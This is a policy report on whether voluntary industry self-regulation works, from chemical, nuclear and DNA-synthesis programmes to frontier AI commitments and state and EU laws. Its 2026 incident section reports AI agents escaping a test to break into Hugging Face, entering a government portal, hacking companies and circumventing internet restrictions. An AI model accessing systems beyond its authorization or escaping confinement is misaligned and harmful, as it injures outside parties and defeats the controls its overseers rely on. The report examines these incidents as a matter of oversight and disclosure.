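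The practices did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. A member could satisfy the rule on continual waste reduction by using less office paper, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies graded their own progress and sent the grades to the association. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled any.

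King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. The companies that joined Responsible Care started out emitting more than this estimate, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while lagging behind companies outside the programme.

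However, the comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. Members may have had older plants that were difficult to clean up, and would have improved slowly anyway. To address this, King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But most members had joined at the start and stayed, so this test depended on the few that joined late or left early. The researchers were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

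Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the pollution of the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, the company has less extra work to do to join Responsible Care, and when it joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too. Because the Louisiana plant's own pollution didn't lead it to join, comparing it with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect. Economists call the New Jersey pressure an instrumental variable.

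Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from New Jersey to Louisiana, but that would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain an increase. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, their earlier draft, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It reported no average reduction, and increases of 7–9% in air pollution appeared in only some versions of the calculation.

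King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less can lead to more pollution because membership works as a smoke screen. If outsiders can't easily tell members apart, a poor performer can benefit from the group's good reputation and make less effort once the pressure on it has eased.

The same programme appears to have done much better at preventing accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had such accidents in 1.59% of plant-years, compared with 1.12% for non-members. But after correcting for self-selection, they concluded that membership had prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

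The estimated effect is large, and it depends on a correction that reverses the sign of the raw data. It implies that without the programme, members would have had accidents in 4.3% of plant-years, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the apparent reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure does not seem reliable.

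Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the contrast. Preventing an explosion saves the company money on liability and insurance, and often requires little more than managers paying attention. Chief executives had to sign their company's safety report and face their peers at quarterly meetings, which may have prompted that attention. By contrast, cutting emissions that are already legal requires expensive equipment and earns the company little.

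Critics had also blamed the lack of independent checks. In 2002 the association announced a new management system and compulsory outside verification of members' security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. But two later studies, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), detected no benefit from certification. One possible reason is that the certifiers examined management systems,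 which a company can improve without changing its plant.

| Study of Responsible Care | Plants and years | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved more slowly; not significant when each company is compared with itself |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9% higher because of membership |
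| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 69% lower because of membership, but imprecise |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821, 1996–2010 | Emissions after compulsory certification | No detectable effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory certification | No detectable effect |

### Other environmental programmes

Responsible Care's poor results were not unusual. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that non-participants did 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants that monitored themselves.

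Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, are a little more positive. They examined seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and concluded that such programmes probably cut pollution by no more than 5% compared with what would have happened anyway. Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* gives the details and shows how easily a programme can appear to succeed. German industry promised in 1995 to cut its fuel use by up to 20% by 2005, and had met most of its targets by 2000. But the cement makers, the only branch with good enough records to check, had improved their fuel efficiency no faster than in the previous two decades.

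The largest estimated effect, 28%, came from an American programme called 33/50, which asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Even this estimate is disputed, because an international treaty was already forcing companies to give up two of the chemicals, and a study that left those two out found that participants' emissions had risen.

Rewards and penalties made only a modest difference. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a tax rebate for signing an energy-saving agreement and took it back if they broke the agreement, but energy use fell by only 2–8%. The incentives mainly increased the number of companies that took part. Wider participation still matters where harm adds up across companies, as pollution does, and it would matter even more where a single company outside the programme could create the hazard.

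### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, partly to avoid stricter regulation. Rees judges the institute a success in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of its early years. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since a second meltdown at any of them could have ended the whole industry.

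INPO is a private regulator funded by its members. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports. About 20 inspectors visit each plant. INPO then grades every plant and announces the grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*.

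Rees called this "management by embarrassment". An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to sit in a room with people whose businesses he is endangering. The grade also affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems.

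If a plant's managers resist, INPO can appeal to their superiors. StoneTurn's review of worker safety in the nuclear industry cites Rees's account of how INPO got the managers replaced at Peach Bottom, the plant with the sleeping operators. INPO's board consists of industry executives, but it rarely overrules the staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut plants down reinforced INPO's programme. Rees called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It had already shut down Peach Bottom, and every operator knew that it could do the same elsewhere. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

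The evidence for INPO's success comes from history and expert judgment. There are no plant-by-plant comparisons like those for Responsible Care, and they would hardly be possible. In concentrated industries nearly every company joins at the same time, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe, so there are no outsiders to compare with. The Commission was also tightening its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of that from INPO's.

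INPO did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. StoneTurn reports that reviews by the Commission, the government's auditors and the operator all concluded that following established procedures would have prevented the damage.

The public can't easily judge INPO's work because INPO keeps its assessments secret. It argues that plant staff would be less frank if the assessments were public, and it fought a nine-year court case against the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to keep them secret. In 1985 a panel of industry leaders advised INPO to name the best and worst plants. This was the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry rejected. Rees could write his book only because one reactor owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and had to release its INPO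 papers under freedom-of-information law.

After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested that offshore drillers copy INPO. Its co-chair, William Reilly, called the institute a great success as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission also saw obstacles to copying it, and contrasts the oil industry with a nuclear industry of only 26 companies.

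### The aviation safety team

In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, aircraft makers and pilots' unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work towards it. The team studies past accidents, and more recently near misses, to find out which causes kill the most people. It then agrees on remedies, such as new training or cockpit equipment, and its members adopt them voluntarily.

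The team credits this work with helping to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The risk did fall, but it is uncertain how much the team contributed. During the same period, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of high ground ahead and so helps prevent one of the deadliest kinds of crash. Flying also became safer in other rich countries. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single one can change the rate considerably.

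Near misses would provide a better test. If the team changes a landing procedure, airlines can check their flight recordings to see whether ground warnings become less frequent at the airports that adopt the change first. Airlines already collect these recordings, and the industry also collects pilots' reports through NASA.

### What happened when the law changed

Reliability rules in the American electricity industry began as voluntary and later became compulsory. In 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east, power companies founded a reliability council whose rules were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility had allowed to grow too tall, while a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint inquiry found several breaches of the voluntary rules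 and recommended making them compulsory, which Congress did in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

The industry body still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator now approves them, and a company that breaks one can be fined. The maximum fine was initially $1 million a day and has since risen with inflation. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, and two years later Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout.

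Texas provides a rough comparison, because protecting power plants against cold remained voluntary there. After a freeze in February 2011 knocked out plants, federal officials advised owners to winterize them. Many had not done enough by February 2021, when a longer and more severe freeze caused plants to fail again and millions of homes lost power. State health officials attributed 246 deaths to that storm. Binding cold-weather standards followed. Ten years of advice had not prevented the 2021 outages, but because the second storm was worse, the comparison doesn't prove that a compulsory standard would have kept the power on.

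Pipeline cybersecurity changed faster. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could issue binding orders to pipeline companies from 2001 but relied on voluntary guidelines. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter an old remote-access account at Colonial Pipeline that required only a password. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

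Within three weeks of the shutdown, the TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, and in July it ordered specific security measures. Operators complained that some of these did not suit their equipment, so in 2022 the agency rewrote the order to specify results and let operators choose how to achieve them. A few years without a similar shutdown would not show that the orders worked, since such attacks were rare before. The speed of the response is more informative. The TSA could act in weeks because it already had the power, whereas the electricity standards took nearly four years from blackout to enforcement.

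In the chemical industry, by contrast, the law allowed the Department of Homeland Security from 2007 to require sites with dangerous chemicals to assess their security and correct weaknesses. Enforcement depended on the department knowing which sites held which chemicals. The West Fertilizer Company never reported to the department, although it held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold.

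The programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites when it lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA, which ran the programme, could still offer free advice, but it could no longer require inspections or screen new employees against the terrorist watchlist. CISA said more than a third of its earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. Presumably some companies stopped correcting such gaps once inspections ended, but the size of that effect is unknown because measuring it would have required inspections.

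DNA synthesis companies have never had a general legal duty of this kind in the United States. They make DNA to order and post it to laboratories, and an order could contain genes from a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a short piece of the smallpox genome by mail order. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed a consortium whose members agreed to check their customers and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. The government published voluntary guidance the following year.

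In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks to disguise them. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments, which could not have given anyone influenza. The disguises made the test harder for suppliers, but anyone planning to misuse the DNA would probably use disguises too.

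The government responded mainly through its research funding. A 2024 framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but other buyers could still use suppliers that don't. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A 2023 bill that would have required suppliers to screen for every buyer expired without a vote in either chamber. Screening costs suppliers money and can drive away impatient customers, while the benefit goes to the public, and Responsible Care did worst in that situation.

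### Would the successful conditions hold for frontier AI?

In the Tuck School of Business article, King summarises the research as showing that effective programmes check compliance impartially, have forums for revising their rules and rely on outside pressure to discipline members. The industry histories suggest a few more conditions, some of which frontier AI meets.

Outside pressure on AI developers is weak so far. CAISI can't order them to fix anything, and no federal agency has the standing power over them that the TSA had over pipelines. The threat of legislation might supply that pressure instead. German industry tightened its fuel targets when the government pressed it to, and fear of regulation helped create INPO. But fear of regulation also helped create Responsible Care, so a threat may produce a programme without making it effective.

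Impartial checking is only partly in place. CAISI's staff examine models, which is more checking than Responsible Care had in its first decade. But the Frontier Model Forum has nothing like INPO's inspection teams, and no developer has its grade read out to its rivals. The disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry also suggest that checkers need to examine the hazard itself, which for an AI developer means testing the models and trying to steal the weights, as well as reading the safety framework.

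The small number of companies is an advantage, because their chief executives can know each other's business and the worst performer can't go unnoticed as it could among 1,500 firms. Their fates are also partly linked, since a catastrophe at one developer would probably bring severe restrictions on all of them. However, they share an interest in avoiding blame as well as harm. King and Lenox argue that the chemical companies were protecting a common reputation, which a trade association can do by improving public perception without reducing pollution.

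Competition is probably the biggest difference from nuclear power. Most American utilities in INPO's early years had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. A developer that holds back a model for three months may lose customers for good. It would also hesitate to let a competitor's engineers inspect its laboratory, as INPO's members do with their plants. Antitrust law also limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking an agreement, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical association was lenient with its members.

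The contrast between accidents and pollution in the Responsible Care studies suggests that voluntary work on AI is most likely to succeed where failures hurt the developer itself. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its weights, and customers dislike models that delete their files, so companies will probably cooperate fairly willingly on security and reliability. They have much less to gain from refusing a profitable customer who might be designing a pathogen, or from delaying a model whose dangers would fall mainly on strangers. DNA suppliers face a similar choice when they receive a suspicious order.

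Another weakness of the Frontier Model Forum is that some developers have not joined, and a single careless developer, like a single careless DNA supplier, can undo the work of the rest. INPO, by contrast, covered every commercial reactor in the United States.

Progress is also hard to measure. The chemical studies were possible only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme. King and Lenox doubted that the same research could have been done in most other industries. Kierans and colleagues describe AI developers' safety practices as highly opaque, so a voluntary programme could fail for years before outsiders noticed. A duty to report incidents would help outsiders notice sooner, even if safety measures remained voluntary.

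Voluntary programmes can still help with a new technology. Morgenstern and Pizer think they make sense when compulsory rules would be premature or slow to introduce, and expect more from them in novel areas, where companies may not yet have made the cheap improvements. Voluntary programmes can also develop rules that later become law. When Congress made electricity standards compulsory in 2005, the industry had been writing and revising them for nearly four decades, so the regulator could start by enforcing rules that engineers already understood.

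## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI developers have kept many of their easier promises, but outsiders can't check most of the harder ones. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the most demanding, a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. California law now requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but breaking the other promises carries no legal penalty in itself.

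| Date | Promise | What developers agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Test models, protect their weights, report what they can do |
| From September 2023 | Companies' own safety frameworks | Add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Publish a framework, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control |
| From August 2024 | Testing agreements with the US and UK governments | Give officials access to new models |
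| June 2026 | Federal model reviews | Give officials up to 30 days with a model before its first release |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly what their models could do. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and pictures, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

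According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies meant to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it didn't cover a new model that only matched the best rival's. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model. It never set up a way to monitor compliance.

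In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and define which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. xAI published only a draft in February, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August.

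Most frameworks depend on thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. The company chooses the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and can rewrite the framework later.

Governments also test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a similar voluntary basis. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly examined new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release.

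Developers have therefore given at least some of the access they promised. But The Next Web points out that the American agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

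The companies scored 53% on average. Scores ranged from 4 points out of 30 for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 25 for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The 74% figure is more relevant to frontier AI, because some of the other ten hardly develop models.

Companies did best at labelling AI-generated audio and pictures, averaging 92%. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or pictures, so they could satisfy the commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

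Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure must be a mistake, because they also report that no company got full marks. Even if the other five companies had each scored two points out of three, the average would have been only 21%.

Scores based on public documents can be too high or too low. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each security question with public documents, so the others could probably reveal more.

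The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company that published a strict policy and then ignored it would get full marks. They also gave credit for small steps, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta earned its child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

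Wang and colleagues also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed what companies did, because they have data from only one point in time. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. They suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were a better fit for the commitments. If so, companies received much of their credit for things they would have done anyway.

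The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, asks experts to grade developers' safety work. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control systems much more capable than today's. Evidently, outside experts can consider a company's safety programme mediocre even if it has done most of what it promised in 2023.

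### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pledging to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not put in place the safeguards the policy required for them. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

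Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

This argument has some force. If one of five about equally advanced developers stops, the public faces nearly the same danger from the other four, and the one that stopped loses customers. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its pledge was valuable mainly because it would have applied even when stopping meant losing business to them. The new promise to pause applies only when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, which is when it has the least to lose by pausing. Anthropic has largely replaced its earlier promise with promises to publish roadmaps and risk reports.

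As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never broke the pledge, because it withdrew the pledge before having to pause. A compliance score would show no failure, even though the public lost a promised protection.

OpenAI had already revised its own framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to say so publicly if it did.

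### The federal model reviews

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary reviews of the most capable AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can request this decision while still developing a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days.

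The test covers only hacking, so the reviews would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone design a biological virus. The order also explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Anthropic disputed the order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment"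 with American interests (Bove, 2026).

While the controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It later set the full release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that the administration had first given the "green light".

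Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless announced the limited launch as "bad news". Two think tanks with quite different politics regard the system as de facto licensing: the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

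They are probably right about these two releases. The government had just taken a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence that developers keep promises voluntarily. Both cases happened before officials had finished designing the reviews, so later reviews may have worked differently.

Outsiders can't easily check whether developers have kept their promises. On 4 August the White House went through a draft of its framework for evaluating AI models with several developers, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered. By contrast,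 a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor can read the requirements before it applies. The Center for American Progress worries that officials working in secret could favour political allies when choosing who gets early access to a model.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test of disclosure

None of the early promises clearly required developers to tell the public when their models harmed someone. How quickly they disclosed such harm is still a useful test, because most of what outsiders know about AI safety comes from the companies.

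In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be confined to a test. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several other cases: OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outsiders' systems without authorization, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident.

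The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and Fortune's coverage. Anadolu Agency and Reuters reported Anthropic's two announcements.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August |
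| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | September at the latest |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude case | Unclear | Unclear | 9 September |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | Unclear | September at the latest |
| Meta testing incident | Unclear | Unclear | 6 August at the latest |

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. A company that runs hundreds of agents capable of hacking should be able to notice sooner. Once OpenAI knew, it disclosed a great deal. It let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's report.

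Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Anthropic announced this ten days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, and Meta's announcement followed within about a week. Perhaps the companies searched their records after the Hugging Face attack and found incidents they had missed. They may also have found it easier to admit a breach once a rival had. In either case, the public might have learned of these incidents much later if the attack had not happened.

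The table probably makes disclosure look better than it is, because it can't include incidents that companies never disclosed. The Institute for Law & AI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. Most of these may be trivial, but only the companies and the researchers they invite can tell. The institute also thinks the Hugging Face attack probably fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

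### The pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, although no law required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

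OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions on the 20th. This time it paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use that let them operate tools, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

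These pauses probably cost the companies more than anything they had agreed to in 2023. But stopping was partly in their own interest, because a developer whose model hacks into other people's systems risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Preventing accidents was likewise partly in the interest of Responsible Care's members.

The August pauses did not test whether a developer would pause for a danger that had not yet materialized while a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's original pledge covered that situation. The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

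### The White House accord

On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino connects its wording on hacking to the summer's incidents. Each company agreed to four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, including whether they access computer systems in unintended ways
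- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
- an independent external auditor that checks the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, and what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The companies do not have to publish the audits, so the public may have to take their word for the results. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

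The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. This seems plausible for a clear falsehood, such as announcing an audit that never took place. Showing that a company had deceived anyone by hiring a lenient auditor would be much harder, because the accord sets no standard for auditors.

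On 3 December, the president's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor; announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; "aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

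Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the signatories will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, although xAI and Nvidia do not belong to it, and forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

No deadline has passed yet, so nobody can say whether the companies will keep these promises. Outsiders could easily verify that each company had hired an auditor if the companies named the firm. But each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle its minimum standards. An auditor could therefore start work without knowing what its client has to achieve, and the client could then write standards that it already meets.

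## What safety duties does the law already place on frontier AI developers?

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose safety duties on frontier developers and carry penalties, unlike the White House accord, which developers can break without being fined. Most of the duties in New York and Illinois do not apply until 2027 or later. The three American laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and none of the three limits how dangerous a model may be. The EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risk.

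The American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it through the State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them.

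| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | As in California, plus registration | As in California, plus registration and a yearly independent audit |
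| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
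| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles reports and registration | Attorney General; the state emergency agency handles reports and registration |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million, but California no more than $1 million for each violation. The total owed to California would depend heavily on how a court counts violations when a failure lasts for weeks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing failure.

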